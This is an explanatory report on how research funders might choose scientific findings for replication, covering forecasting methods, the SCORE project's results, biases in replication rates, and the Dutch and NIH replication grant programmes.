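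It would be better to count the results that depend on a claim. Suppose 60 papers cite a finding that a certain blood marker tracks stress. Fifty-five mention it in passing, and five use the marker to measure stress. Two of those five confirm their results with a second measure, so only the other three would be undermined if the marker turned out to be useless. If ten later results depend entirely on those three, 13 results depend on the original claim. The papers reporting those ten results may not cite the original paper, so its citation count can both overstate and understate how much depends on it.

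Counting dependent results takes a lot of reading. Serra-Garcia and Gneezy had to go through nearly 2,500 papers citing 34 studies that had failed to replicate, just to see whether the papers acknowledged the failure. Software that classifies citations could speed this up, but someone would still need to check whether a later result has independent support.

Citations also miss much of the use of research outside science. Isager and colleagues list clinical, political and educational influence among the things that citation counts measure poorly. Other records cover some of this use, but most of them take time to build up:

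| Type of reliance | What a funder may see at publication | What appears later |
|---|---|---|
| Medical guidelines | A guideline review that is waiting for the result | Recommendations based on the claim |
| Clinical trials | A planned trial that assumes the claim is true | Trials under way and patients enrolled |
| Patents | The original team's own application, if public | Other inventors' patents that use the finding |
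| Software | Use of an earlier version or preprint code | Programs that need the code to run |
| Dependent results | Other claims in the same paper that assume it | Later studies that would fall with it |

These records need interpretation too, because a guideline may mention a study only as background, and a patent may protect an invention that nobody ever uses. The measures also have no common unit, so a funder can't add two patents to one guideline. A funder can instead rank claims separately on each measure, or estimate what is at stake in the most important decision that depends on each claim.

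Some kinds of reliance on a finding are visible before they begin, so a funder does not need to forecast them far in advance. Bekkers argues that claims should pass a replication before anyone bases clinical practice on them. A funder could watch for draft guidelines and newly registered trials, and commission a replication when one of them first depends on an unreplicated claim. By then it would know what was at stake, and most of the patients would not yet have been treated. The replication would have to finish before the guideline committee met or the trial began enrolling, which may be impossible if the original study took years. In basic research a funder often has no such warning, because a laboratory that builds on a finding seldom announces it until its own paper comes out.

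## Can anyone tell in advance which findings will fail?

A funder that knows how many people rely on a claim still has to judge how doubtful it is. Sample sizes and Bayes factors measure doubt indirectly. A more direct approach is to ask people, or train a computer, to forecast whether a replication would succeed.

### Why the likeliest failure is rarely the best target

*Predicting the replicability of social and behavioural science claims in COVID-19 preprints* (Marcoci and colleagues, 2025) describes how such forecasts could help choose which claims to replicate. Claims almost certain to succeed or fail would need no replication, and the money could go to important claims whose outcome is hard to predict.

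A funder that replicates the claims most likely to fail can learn less than one that picks more uncertain claims. Suppose a replication has 90% power and a 5% false-positive rate. If a claim has a 50% chance of being true, the forecast chance of a successful replication is 48%, and the expected gain is 0.85 times the claim's value. If the claim has a 10% chance of being true, the forecast falls to 14% and the expected gain to 0.09 times its value. A funder looking for failures would choose the second claim and usually see it fail, but would learn only about a tenth as much as from the first.

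There are exceptions. If many people still use a claim that forecasters expect to fail, a replication may be worthwhile because users can dismiss a forecast more easily than a result. A funder with a particular decision in mind should choose findings whose forecasts are near the break-even point for that decision, which was 37.5% for the ministry in the earlier example.

A forecast of replication success also depends on the size of the replication. Vu and Faridani estimate that if just-significant findings in experimental economics were replicated with samples of the original size, most failures would occur because the samples were too small to detect a real effect. A funder should tell forecasters how large the replication will be, or it may mistake doubt about a small sample for doubt about the claim.

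### How a prediction market works

In a prediction market, traders buy and sell contracts that pay, for example, $1 if a replication succeeds and nothing if it fails. A trader who thinks success has a 60% chance will buy at 45 cents, expecting to gain 15 cents, and her purchase pushes the price up. A trader who thinks the price is too high will sell, or buy the opposite contract. When trading closes, the organisers read the final price as the group's forecast, so a price of 62 cents means a 62% chance of success.

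These markets are often too small for every buyer to find a seller, so a computer program can take the other side of each trade. Chakravorti, Fraleigh and colleagues (2026), in *Human-AI Collaboration for Estimating Scientific Replicability*, used a common pricing method called the logarithmic market scoring rule. In its standard form, the price of a success contract is

$$p = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(q_S - q_F)/b}}$$

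where q_S and q_F are the numbers of success and failure contracts that traders hold, and b is a constant chosen by the organisers. If b is 10, a net purchase of four success contracts moves the price from 50 to 60 cents. If b is 100, the same purchase moves it to only 51 cents. A low b lets one confident trader swing the forecast, while a high b can leave the price stuck near its starting point.

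Chakravorti and colleagues recruited 97 researchers in 2023 to trade on 30 SCORE replications whose results were not yet public. Participants received the papers two days in advance and had $25 to invest in each of five markets, which stayed open for 12 hours. They kept their winnings from one market, drawn at random. Most said that they had traded on their own beliefs about the claims, though some had followed price movements and others had no clear strategy.

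The contracts can pay out only if somebody runs the replication. If a market covers thousands of claims and only a few dozen will be tested, traders have little financial reason to read any one paper carefully.

### How structured group judgement works

The repliCATS project, based at the University of Melbourne, uses discussion in place of trading. Its method is the IDEA protocol, which stands for investigate, discuss, estimate and aggregate:

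1. Each member of a small group reads the paper and privately gives a lowest plausible probability of replication, a highest one and a best estimate, with reasons.
2. The group sees everyone's estimates and reasons, and discusses them.
3. Each member privately gives a second set of estimates.
4. The organisers combine the second-round estimates mathematically into one forecast.

Suppose five members start with best estimates of 30%, 40%, 45%, 70% and 80% that a finding will replicate, an average of 53%. During the discussion, one of them points out that the treatment group was already healthier before the study began. The estimates then change to 30%, 35%, 40%, 45% and 50%, and the average falls to 40%. Members give both rounds of estimates privately, so the most senior member can't sway the others' first estimates and nobody has to back down in public.

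Marcoci and colleagues asked groups of people to predict whether 100 claims from early social science preprints about COVID-19 would replicate. Other teams then ran high-powered replications of 29 of the claims. Groups of experienced participants classified 61% of those 29 correctly, and groups of beginners 69%. Someone who predicted success every time would have been right 66% of the time, since 19 of the 29 replicated. Both groups' average forecasts, 65% and 69%, were close to the overall replication rate, but neither group was good at telling which claims would fail.

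### How accurate have human forecasters been?

Marcoci and colleagues report that prediction markets in four replication projects correctly predicted the outcome for 73% of 103 findings. But experts did no better than chance on 22 tests of whether established theories held in new settings. In another study, of five mouse experiments in cancer biology, experts correctly predicted whether results would be statistically significant in only 30% of cases. None of the five replicated. More recently, in *Using prediction markets and forecasting surveys to predict 28 replication outcomes*, Chandrashekar, Viganola and colleagues (2026) found a correlation of 0.43 between market prices and outcomes, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.07 to 0.69. They conclude that running a replication is much more informative than forecasting one.

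SCORE commissioned the largest set of human forecasts, covering 3,000 papers. The Replication Markets team used surveys and prediction markets, and the repliCATS team used group discussion. The Center for Open Science's *Large-Scale Collaboration Releases New Findings on Research Credibility* (2026) gives success rates of 76% and 78% for the best-performing metric of each method. *Large-scale human predictions of the replicability of published social and behavioural science*, by Mody and colleagues, gives 76% for the markets and 78% for repliCATS, the reverse of the order in the Center's announcement.

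The difference between 76% and 78% accuracy hardly matters, because the teams tested their forecasts on only 37 replications, and 28 correct forecasts gives the first figure and 29 the second. Each figure is uncertain by about 14 percentage points in either direction. Both are also the highest in a range of results. The *repliCATS-SCORE* dataset contains 38 ways of combining the group members' judgements, and a funder has to choose one before knowing which will do best. The median accuracy was 73% for the markets and 68% for repliCATS.

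How good these figures are depends on the base rate, the share of the 37 claims that replicated. About half of all SCORE replications succeeded. If the 37 were similar, giving the same answer every time would score about 50%, and both teams clearly did better. If the base rate was 65%, as with the COVID-19 preprints, the median repliCATS result was hardly better than always predicting success.

Another measure, the area under the curve (AUC), avoids this problem. It is the probability that a randomly chosen claim that replicated had a higher forecast than a randomly chosen claim that did not, so guessing scores 0.5 whatever the base rate. Both teams had a median AUC of 0.76. Forecasts of this quality can help rank candidates but can't establish whether a particular claim will replicate. If half of all claims replicate and forecasters are right three times in four, a quarter of the claims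 they expect to fail will replicate.

### Predicting from statistics and from text

Groups of experts are slow and expensive to assemble, so researchers have tried to automate the forecasts. In *Predicting the replicability of social science lab experiments* (2019), Altmejd, Dreber and colleagues trained statistical models on the results of four replication projects. Useful predictors included the original sample size and effect size, and whether the claim concerned a single effect or an interaction between two variables. In a preregistered test on new replications, the models predicted 71% of outcomes correctly, with an AUC of 0.73.

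Vu and Faridani's model uses even less information. It needs only the original test statistics and the rule replicators followed to set their sample sizes. Its forecasts were measured by Brier score, where lower is better and always forecasting 50% scores 0.25. On 70 replications the model scored 0.216, compared with 0.220 for prediction markets. It did better than the markets in economics (0.188 against 0.226) and worse in social science papers from *Nature* and *Science* (0.217 against 0.190). In psychology both scored 0.243, barely better than always forecasting 50%. The overall difference is too small to show that the model is better, but the model costs far less than a market.

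Yang, Youyou and Uzzi (2020) claimed that a model could predict whether a paper's findings would replicate from its text. In 2023, Youyou and colleagues trained a text model on 388 papers with known replication results and used it to score more than 14,000 psychology papers. They suggested that such scores could help decide which studies to replicate.

Narayanan, Kapoor and colleagues criticise this work in *ML is useful for many things, but not for predicting scientific replicability* (2023). They consider the training set of 388 papers very small and unrepresentative, since most came from prestigious journals and all had been chosen for replication projects. Machine-learning models often become much less accurate when new cases differ even slightly from the training data. Youyou and colleagues had checked that a model trained on one subfield worked in another, but every paper in that check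 came from the same unusual set. They also recommended the model for studies that are especially hard to replicate, such as those that run for years. These studies are probably the least like the papers it was trained on. Mottelson and Kontogiorgos separately found that the model relied on writing style, which varies between subfields for reasons unrelated to whether findings are true.

### SCORE's three machine systems

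SCORE was a harder test of automated forecasting. *Innovations in machine assessment of replicability* (Rajtmajer, Balaji and colleagues, 2026) describes three systems, called Synthetic Markets, MACROSCORE and A+. Their developers had a large set of claims and human judgements but few replication results, so they designed the systems to predict what human experts would say about a claim. This meant that even a system that predicted the experts perfectly would have repeated their mistakes. The systems matched the overall distribution of expert judgements modestly well, but they failed to separate claims that replicated from claims that did not.

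Synthetic Markets had looked much better in an early test. It is a prediction market in which all the traders are computer programs, or bots. Each bot buys contracts on papers that resemble ones from past replications, based on 41 features such as p-values, sample size and citations. In *A Synthetic Prediction Market for Estimating Confidence in Published Work*, Rajtmajer, Griffin and colleagues (2022) reported 89% accuracy, but only for the 68 of 192 papers that were similar enough to earlier ones for the bots to trade. A funder who used the market for those 68 and tossed a coin for the other 124 would have been right about 64% of the time. The training and test papers also came from the same five replication projects.

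Chakravorti and colleagues later trained bots on 402 replication results and tested them on the 30 SCORE claims. Every final price was between 61 and 76 cents, so the bots in effect predicted that all 30 would replicate, and 17 did. When human researchers traded alongside the bots, the prices varied more but predicted the correct outcome for only 16 claims, counting any price above 50 cents as a prediction of replication. The paper concludes that these mixed markets matched or outperformed the bots in most fields, based on the average distance between price and outcome. But the final prices give a Brier score of about 0.25 with or without the human traders, which is no better than forecasting 50% for every claim.

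### The Predicting Replicability Challenge

In 2025, the Center for Open Science opened the problem to outside teams in a public competition. It gave them past replication results for training and asked for a probability of success for each new claim. Entrants could use any automated method, including language models. The Center scored them by the Brier score,

$$\text{Brier score} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(f_i - o_i)^2$$

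where f is the forecast and o is 1 if the replication succeeded and 0 if it failed. A forecast of 70% therefore scores 0.09 after a success and 0.49 after a failure.

| | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claims scored | 132 | 130 | 41 |
| Claims that replicated | 52% | 55% | 46% |
| Teams | 10 | 15 | 15 |
| Teams that beat a Brier score of 0.25 | 0 | 15 | 8 |
| Replication rate in the top-rated fifth of claims | 4 points above the bottom fifth | 78% | 61% |
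| Replication rate in the bottom-rated fifth | | 33% | 29% |

A good Brier score requires resolution, which means giving higher probabilities to claims that replicate than to those that don't, and calibration, which means giving probabilities that match the actual success rates. In the first round, about half the claims replicated whether teams had given them a 10% or a 90% chance. Resolution and calibration both improved a great deal in the second round.

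Teams in the second round could train on the first round's results, and the claims in both rounds came from SCORE, so some of what the teams learned may have been specific to SCORE's replications. The claims in the third round came from a different project, on health behaviour, and fewer of them replicated. The Center suggests that teams had grown used to the higher success rates of the earlier rounds, and the claims they rated most likely to succeed did replicate much less often than they expected. Resolution held up better, although a fifth of the 41 claims is only about eight.

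The comparison slightly favors the teams, because it uses each team's best model and the Center allowed each team up to three sets of forecasts in the first round. After the second round, the Center wrote that models would need to score consistently below 0.20 to be a viable way of evaluating research. Forecasts in that round would have scored about 0.23 if they had been perfectly calibrated but had only sorted claims into a top fifth, a bottom fifth and the rest.

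Even so, a funder looking for claims with near-even odds of replicating could make some use of a predictor like those in the second round. The funder could give lower priority to the top fifth, where almost four in five claims replicated, but should be slower to drop the bottom fifth, since a claim with a one-in-three chance of replicating is still very uncertain.

### What is known about large language models

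Leakage is a problem here too, because a language model's training data may already include the result of a famous replication. No published study appears to have tested language models only on replications that finished after their training data end. The Center's competition comes close because it withheld the outcomes from entrants, but its summaries do not report how language models compared with other methods.

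Saynova, Hansson and colleagues (2025), in *Identifying Non-Replicable Social Science Studies with Language Models*, had language models answer as if they were participants in 14 behavioural studies, and checked whether the simulated answers showed the original effect. Nine of the studies had replicated. The best model reached an F1 score of 77%, which combines the share of target cases a model finds with the share of its claimed finds that are correct. If the target was successful replication, a program that always predicted success would have scored 78%. The models are now out of date, and the replication results were already known.

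Language models have done better at the related task of predicting experimental results. *Evaluating the Use of Large Language Models as Synthetic Social Agents* (2025) describes research in which GPT-4 predicted the direction and relative size of effects in many social science experiments, including unpublished ones, often more reliably than human experts. This could help a funder spot published effects that look implausibly large. But journals publish many surprising results, and a model that predicts most experiments correctly may still be unable to tell which of the surprising, statistically significant results were flukes.

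Selecting claims that are about as likely to replicate as to fail also requires a model with reliable estimates of its own uncertainty. Scale Labs' *SciPredict*, a 2026 test on experiments in the natural sciences, found that leading models were about as accurate as human experts, but their confidence was a poor guide to whether their predictions were right. The Center for Open Science plans to compare language-model agents with expert teams who will not know which papers other researchers are replicating.

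### Writing for the predictor

All these tests used papers whose authors did not know a program would score their work. If funders or journals acted on the scores, authors would have a reason to raise them. Narayanan and colleagues cite Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being a good measure once people use it to make decisions. An author can change a paper's style in an afternoon, or have a language model do it, without changing the study.

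In the second round of the competition, the top-rated fifth of claims replicated 78% of the time and the bottom-rated fifth 33%. If the researchers behind the bottom fifth learned to write papers that scored as highly as the top fifth, this larger high-scoring group would replicate only about 56% of the time, almost exactly the average for the round. A funder that skipped high-scoring claims would then miss many of the doubtful ones. Honest researchers who wrote plainly might also attract more checks than careless researchers who had studied the predictor.

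Some features are harder to fake than others. An author who doubles her sample to get a better score also makes her finding more reliable. A p-value is easier to fake than a larger sample, but the usual small adjustments would gain an author little. Vu and Faridani estimate that moving a p-value from 0.06 to 0.049 hardly changes the predicted chance of replication. In experimental economics, a predicted chance of 80% in a replication of the original size requires a p-value below 0.00006. An honest researcher would usually need a large effect or a large sample to get a p-value that low, but someone who invents data can produce any p-value.

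A funder could keep its predictor secret or retrain it often, but retraining requires new replication results. If the funder replicates only the claims that the predictor selects, it will never learn how many high-scoring claims would have failed. To check whether the predictor still works, it would have to spend part of its budget replicating claims chosen regardless of score.

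## What does a replication rate measure?

A replication rate is the share of attempted replications that succeed. It can differ from the share of a field's findings that are true, because it also depends on which findings the replicators picked, how large they made their samples and what they counted as success.

The choice of findings alone can change the replication rate a great deal. Suppose a field has 1,000 findings and half would replicate. Replicators like to test doubtful claims, so they pick 20 of the 500 findings that would fail and only 10 of the 500 that would succeed. Their replication rate is 10 out of 30, or 33%, although the true rate is 50%. Running ten times as many replications, chosen in the same way, would narrow the margin of error but still give 33%.

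### Correcting the rate with weights

A funder can undo this bias if it knows each finding's chance of selection. Nobody knows which findings would fail, so the chances have to depend on something known in advance, such as sample size. Suppose a field has 1,000 findings from small samples, of which 30% would replicate, and 1,000 from large samples, of which 70% would. The funder picks 80 of the small-sample findings and 20 of the large-sample ones at random. It can expect 24 of the small-sample findings and 14 of the large-sample ones to replicate, a raw rate of 38%.

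Each small-sample finding had an 8% chance of selection, so each one drawn stands for 12.5 findings. Each large-sample finding had a 2% chance and stands for 50. The corrected rate is

$$\hat{R} = \frac{\sum_i y_i/\pi_i}{\sum_i 1/\pi_i}$$

where y is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure, and π is the chance of selection. Here that gives (24 × 12.5 + 14 × 50) / 2,000, or 50%. The correction costs a little precision. The weighted estimate is uncertain by about 11 percentage points either way, compared with 10 for a simple random sample of 100. In return, the funder gets 80 replications of the findings it doubts more, instead of about 50.

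If replicators choose what interests them, nobody knows the value of π. An observed rate of 33% is then consistent with a true rate of 50% if they were twice as likely to pick a finding that would fail as one that would replicate, 60% if they were three times as likely, and 20% if they were half as likely. The true rate cannot be determined from the replication results alone. Weighting also fails for findings that had no chance of selection. If nobody will repeat a ten-year field study, no weight can make laboratory experiments represent it.

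### How the large projects chose their targets

The Open Science Collaboration's psychology project, completed in 2015, replicated 100 findings from the 2008 issues of three journals. According to *Can the Replication Rate Tell Us About Publication Bias?* (Vu, 2022), the project usually tested the last experiment in an article, and when no team replicated an article, it was mostly because doing so wasn't feasible. Only 36% of the significant findings replicated. A smaller project in experimental economics avoided selecting among eligible findings by replicating all 18 laboratory experiments of a certain design that two leading journals published between 2011 and 2014. Its replication rate was 61%, but that figure describes only those two journals.

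The cancer biology project deliberately chose famous papers. In *An open investigation of the reproducibility of cancer biology research*, Errington, Iorns and colleagues (2014) accepted that a large random sample gives the best estimate of a replication rate, but argued that findings without impact do not need replication. For each year from 2010 to 2012, they listed the 400 most cited cancer papers in each of two databases. They ranked the papers by citations and online attention and took the top 50, after excluding clinical trials, reviews and studies that needed rare samples or equipment.

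*Investigating the replicability of preclinical cancer biology* (Errington, Mathur and colleagues, 2021) reports that the project completed only 50 of the 193 experiments in its final plan, covering 23 of the 53 papers. Many papers described their methods too briefly, and some original researchers did not share data or materials. If about half of the 50 completed experiments succeeded, the rate for all 193 could be anywhere from 13% to 87%, depending on how the other 143 would have turned out. Neither extreme is plausible, but laboratories that keep good records and share materials may also do more reliable work, in which case the project's rate is too high even for famous papers.

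SCORE started with a much better sampling frame. As *Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences* explains, its staff drew the 3,900 papers at random from 62 journals, balancing them by journal and year, and the 1,500 eligible papers still had almost the same mix of disciplines. Randomness ended when staff matched papers with teams, since practical limits then decided which 198 papers the teams started on and which 164 they finished. Psychologists took on far more than their share:

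| Discipline | Eligible papers | Papers with a completed replication | Share completed | Replication rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Business | 294 | 36 | 12% | 47.2% |
| Economics | 255 | 24 | 9% | 42.5% |
| Education | 172 | 13 | 8% | 63.1% |
| Political science | 212 | 15 | 7% | 52.0% |
| Psychology | 369 | 58 | 16% | 49.0% |
| Sociology | 198 | 18 | 9% | 51.1% |
| All | 1,500 | 164 | 11% | 49.3% |

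Weighting the disciplines by their share of eligible papers raises the overall rate only from 49.3% to 49.9%, because the rates are similar and the most unusual one, for education, comes from 13 papers. This weighting doesn't correct for differences within a discipline between the papers that attracted a team and those that didn't. The true rate for the 1,500 papers would be 59% if papers that would fail were one and a half times as likely to attract a team as papers that would replicate, and 39% if they were two-thirds as likely. SCORE's published 95% confidence interval, from 43.8% to 54.7%, does not include this uncertainty.

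### One replication, several verdicts

SCORE's main criterion for success was a statistically significant result with the same pattern as the original. By that standard, 49.3% of papers and 55.1% of the 274 tested claims replicated. The figure for papers weights each paper equally, however many of its claims the teams tested, so papers with several tested claims must have had a somewhat higher replication rate than the rest.

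The project compared thirteen criteria, which gave replication rates from 28.6% to 74.8%. An invented example shows how the criteria can classify the same result differently. In it, the original study has a correlation of 0.25 among 206 people and the replication has one of 0.10 among 545, matching SCORE's median effects and sample sizes.

| Criterion | The example | Verdict | SCORE papers that met it |
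|---|---|---|---|
| Replication is significant in the original direction | p = 0.02 | Success | 49% |
| Original effect lies in the replication's 95% interval | 0.25 is outside 0.02 to 0.18 | Failure | 29% |
| Replication effect lies in the original's 95% interval | 0.10 is outside 0.12 to 0.37 | Failure | 39% |
| Both studies combined are significant | p < 0.001 | Success | 75% |
| Replication effect is not clearly too small for the original study to have had 33% power | 0.10 is close to the limit of 0.11 | Success | 69% |

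Combining the two studies is lenient because every original result was positive. Checking whether the original effect lies in the replication's interval is strict, and it gets stricter as larger replications narrow the interval. A researcher who wants to know whether an effect exists can reasonably count the example as a success, but an engineer or doctor who needs an effect of 0.25 should count it as a failure.

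The rate also depends on what kinds of finding a project includes. The cancer biology project included some null results, which are claims that there was no effect. It combined five criteria and counted a finding as replicated if it passed at least three. By that standard, 40% of positive effects and 80% of null effects replicated, for an overall rate of 46%. A replication that finds no effect usually counts in favour of a null result, so a project could raise its rate by including more null results.

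### Why positive results shrink

A teacher who retests only the pupils with the highest marks will usually see their average fall, because some of them were lucky the first time. Statisticians call this regression to the mean. It affects replication studies because researchers mostly replicate significant results, and an estimate is more likely to be significant if it is too high by chance.

Vu gives an example in which many teams study a drug with a true effect of 2.5, and each estimate has a standard error of 1. Only estimates of about 2 or more are significant, and those average 2.99. Replicators then choose a sample size that would give 90% power if the original estimate were correct. An original estimate of 2 leads to a large replication with 98% power to detect the true effect, while an estimate of 4 leads to a small one with 53% power. Overall, 77% of the replications succeed, even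 though the drug works, everybody is honest and the replicators aimed for 90%.

The 77% replication rate stays the same whether journals publish every result or only the significant ones, because it includes only findings that were originally significant. A reform that persuaded journals to publish null results could therefore succeed without changing the replication rate, unless it also made researchers less inclined to manipulate their results.

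Vu then used the original studies to predict the replication rates in two real projects that had aimed for 92% power. The model predicted 60% for experimental economics, where 61% of findings replicated, and 54% for psychology, where only 36% did. Regression to the mean and related problems with planning sample sizes can therefore explain the whole shortfall in economics and about two-thirds of it in psychology. Selective analysis and differences between the studies may explain the rest. The choice of targets may also contribute, since the model assumes that replicators picked at random from the published significant findings.

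SCORE also replicated only positive results, and its team expects some regression to the mean because about 10% of the outcomes in a subsample of its papers were not significant. But that 10% includes only the published null results that SCORE excluded, not any that journals had rejected. If journals had rejected every null result, the figure would be zero, and the published effects would still be inflated.

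SCORE's replications were large, with a median power of 99.6% to detect the original effect, but their power to detect the true effect may have been much lower. A true correlation of 0.10 would replicate about 30% of the time with 206 participants, 65% with 545 and 90% with 1,050. The replication rate therefore depends partly on sample size, even when the claim is true.

The share of failed replications can therefore greatly overstate the share of false claims, as *Statistical Methods for Replicability Assessment* (2019) shows for small effects. Suppose 5% of false claims replicate by chance. SCORE's replication rate of 49.3% would then mean that 52% of the claims were true if true claims have a 90% chance of replicating, or 74% if they have only a 65% chance. The paper also shows that shrinking effects are weak evidence of a problem. In the 2015 psychology project, 83% of effects were smaller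 in the replication, but regression to the mean can produce an even higher share if the true effects are small.

Chance does not explain all the failed replications. In 9.7% of SCORE's papers, the replication found a significant result that contradicted the original pattern. If the true effects were zero, chance would produce a significant result in the opposite direction only about 2.5% of the time. Some failures probably reflect errors or real differences between the original studies and their replications.

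### Are the verdicts themselves unreliable?

Such differences are the starting point for Buzbas and Devezer (2026), in *The Difference Between "Replicable" and "Not Replicable" Is Not Itself Scientifically Replicable*. No replication copies the original exactly, and each choice of participants, materials and procedure may have its own chance of success. In one of their models, all the replications in a project share the same chance, which depends on choices that could have been different. More replications then reveal more about those particular choices but nothing about the alternatives. If ρ is the resulting correlation between outcomes, m replications are worth only

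$$m_e = \frac{m}{1 + (m-1)\rho}$$

independent ones. With a ρ of 0.10, the psychology project's 100 replications are worth about 9, and SCORE's 274 are worth about 10.

Ten independent replications would leave SCORE's rate uncertain by about 30 percentage points either way. But Buzbas and Devezer themselves say replication projects do not follow this model. In SCORE, different teams tested different claims and made their own choices each time. In the model they consider realistic, the correlation disappears and the usual margin of error applies, about 6 points for 274 claims. They keep the other model to show what can go wrong when people treat a replication rate as a fixed property of a result.

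Their more convincing point is that one verdict per finding cannot show how much findings differ in how reliably they replicate. A rate of 50% could come from a field in which half of the findings always replicate and half never do, or from one in which every finding replicates half of the time. A single replication is enough to settle a claim only in the first field. Researchers can tell the two fields apart by replicating the same findings at least twice and checking how often the results agree. SCORE did this for only 18 claims.

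Buzbas and Devezer also reanalyse Many Labs 4, in which 17 laboratories repeated an experiment on whether thinking about death makes people defend their worldview. Only one laboratory replicated the result. Buzbas and Devezer estimate that the laboratories differed too much to allow any conclusion about the replication rate. However, their estimate treats all the variation in measured effects as real differences between laboratories, although they concede that the measurements are noisy. The measured effects had a standard deviation of 0.25. With about 93 participants per laboratory, chance alone would produce a standard deviation of about 0.21, so it could account for roughly two-thirds of the variance.

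The measured effects are also more informative than the verdicts. They average 0.06, with a 95% confidence interval from about −0.07 to 0.18, compared with 1.29 for the original study after Buzbas and Devezer convert its result to the same scale. The 17 laboratories can't rule out a small effect, but they clearly found nothing close to the original one. This supports the authors' complaint that simple verdicts discard information, but also shows that imperfect replications can together answer a useful question.

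Buzbas and Devezer also object to averaging over very different kinds of research, as SCORE does. An average of 49.3% is a reasonable summary of how a varied group of papers would do overall, but it doesn't mean that any particular paper in the group has a 49% chance of replicating.

### Estimating the rate from p-values

Vu and Faridani estimate replicability without running any replications, so they don't have to choose which findings to replicate. Their method uses the test statistics in a whole literature to estimate how large the true effects are. It then calculates how often a finding with a given p-value would be significant again, in the same direction, in a new study of the same size. This rate is the same whether or not journals prefer significant results, because the calculation compares only findings with the same p-value, and the model assumes that journals treat those alike.

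At a p-value of 0.05, the expected replication rate is 25% in experimental economics, 22% in psychology and 10% for social science experiments in *Nature* and *Science*. At 0.01, the rates are 40%, 37% and 23%. A second version of the method makes fewer assumptions about the true effects but needs much more data. It gives 34% for randomised trials in economics with a p-value of 0.05, and 43% to 50% for economic studies that look for natural comparisons in existing data. Vu and Faridani attribute most of these differences to sample size. They estimate that larger samples in the three replication projects raised the projects' success rates by about a third.

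They report that the model's predictions matched the outcomes of 70 real replications well enough that they could not reject perfect calibration. But 70 is a small sample for such a test, and pooling three fields can hide errors that cancel out. Vu's similar model from 2022 overestimated the replication rate in psychology by 18 percentage points. The method also assumes that replicators repeat the study exactly and that p-values were reported honestly.

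These assumptions make the estimate a poor substitute for replications but a useful benchmark. It estimates how often findings would replicate if only chance and small samples caused failures, so a much lower observed rate suggests that the failures have other causes too. This benchmark is fairer than the 92% power that replicators planned for. Buzbas and Devezer also reject planned power as a benchmark, because it was calculated from inflated original effects.

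### Random draws and their cost

Kühberger and Schulte-Mecklenbeck (2018), in *Selecting target papers for replication*, argue for choosing targets at random. They think replications are likely to fail if replicators choose papers because they doubt the findings or because the studies are easy to repeat. The claim about doubted findings is plausible, but there is less evidence for the claim about easy studies. SCORE's team says expensive studies could just as easily be more replicable than cheap ones as less. In its data, 48% of papers replicated when teams collected new data and 51% when they used existing data, which is usually cheaper. This comparison is only a rough guide because it leaves out every study that nobody managed to repeat.

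Clearer Thinking's *Transparent Replications* project replicates psychology studies from randomly chosen recent papers in leading journals. Its results can therefore provide some evidence about current research, but little about papers outside those journals. SCORE's papers, by contrast, date from 2009 to 2018.

The main drawback of drawing at random is that many of the replications will be of little use to anyone. By Lewandowsky and Oberauer's figure, nearly 40% of psychology articles receive five or fewer citations in three years, so a random sample of 100 would include about 40 of them. A funder can do better by giving widely used findings higher odds of selection. Suppose it draws 70 findings from the most widely used tenth of the field and 30 from the rest. After weighting, its estimate for the whole field would have a margin of error of about 16 percentage points instead of 10, but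 it would have replicated 70 widely used findings instead of about ten.

Either kind of draw works only if the funder completes nearly all the replications it selects. SCORE offered teams 1,500 papers and finished 11% of them, so the teams' choices could affect the rate more than the original random sampling did. If a funder drew 100 papers and paid for 90 completed replications, its sample would be smaller, but selection could distort the rate much less. If half of the 90 succeeded, the ten missing studies could move the rate up or down by at most five points. To complete that many, the funder would have to remove studies that nobody could afford to repeat before the draw, and say that its rate does not cover them.

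## How have funders chosen what to replicate?

Most funders have asked researchers to propose findings to replicate and let experts choose among the proposals. The experts can choose only findings that someone proposes, so a programme's results depend heavily on who applies. Few funders have drawn replication targets at random.

### The Dutch grants

In 2016 the Dutch research council, NWO, set aside €3 million for replication grants over three years. *How Research Funders Can Support Replication* (2026), a retrospective by Amy de Bruïne and two co-authors in Issues in Science and Technology, calls NWO the first national funder to offer such grants. Lakens (2016), who had lobbied for the fund, wrote that the effort had taken about four years.

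Anyone with a PhD and a post at an eligible Dutch institution could propose a target. According to DANS, the Dutch national data archive, the target had to be "cornerstone research", meaning it had substantially affected theory or policy. Applicants had to explain why the original study qualified and why it was important to replicate. Editage reports that applicants could not propose their own studies. They could ask for money either to collect new data or to reanalyse the original data, so some grants paid for reproductions and robustness checks.

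The first round funded nine projects with €1 million, or about €110,000 each. Erasmus University Rotterdam lists some of the targets, including whether thyroid hormones influence premature birth, whether young people who try e-cigarettes are more likely to smoke tobacco within a year, and whether pupil size shows how interested people are. The first two could affect medical care or regulation. The third matters mainly to psychologists, so reviewers seem to have interpreted "cornerstone" broadly.

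NWO could fund only about one proposal in ten, and Isager and colleagues note that peers had rated many of the proposals highly. At that success rate, nine grants imply about 90 applications. If each took two weeks to write, the applicants together spent about three and a half years writing them. When so many good proposals fail, small differences between reviewers' scores decide which findings get replicated.

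The Dutch have kept the same approach. In December 2025, Open Science NL, a body within NWO, awarded 27 replication grants worth €5.2 million, or about €190,000 each. VU Amsterdam's *Open Science NL grants for open science infrastructure and replication studies* (2025) lists projects on honesty in different societies, the immune response to cancer, and the flow of rock in the Earth's mantle, among others. Grantees could vary the original design slightly.

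Most of what is known about how well the programme worked comes from people who took part in it. De Bruïne and her co-authors describe what they learned from ten years of the grants. In *Replication studies in the Netherlands*, Derksen, Meirmans and colleagues draw on their experience of running replications to make recommendations for funders, publishers and universities. These accounts are useful for improving the grants, but they can't show whether another way of choosing would have found better targets. To find that out, NWO would have had to pick some targets by a different method and compare how people used the results.

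Germany's research ministry has also relied on proposals, in a narrower field. In 2018 it invited teams to propose confirmatory studies of promising preclinical results, meaning results from animals or cells that might lead to a treatment, and expert reviewers chose among the proposals. The ministry wanted to know which treatments were ready for trials in patients, so a doubtful finding that nobody wants to turn into a treatment is unlikely to attract an application, even if many laboratories build on it.

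### Paying researchers to have their own work checked

In October 2024, the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) tried a different approach with its Replication to Enhance Research Impact Initiative, which offered up to about $50,000 a study for a contract laboratory to repeat an experiment. Applicants had to give the laboratory their methods, protocols and any unique materials as soon as the award began. Good Science Project's *A Tentative Venture into Replication at NIH* (2024) points out that nobody can supply all of these for someone else's study, so applicants would in effect be nominating their own work, and researchers with something to hide would not apply.

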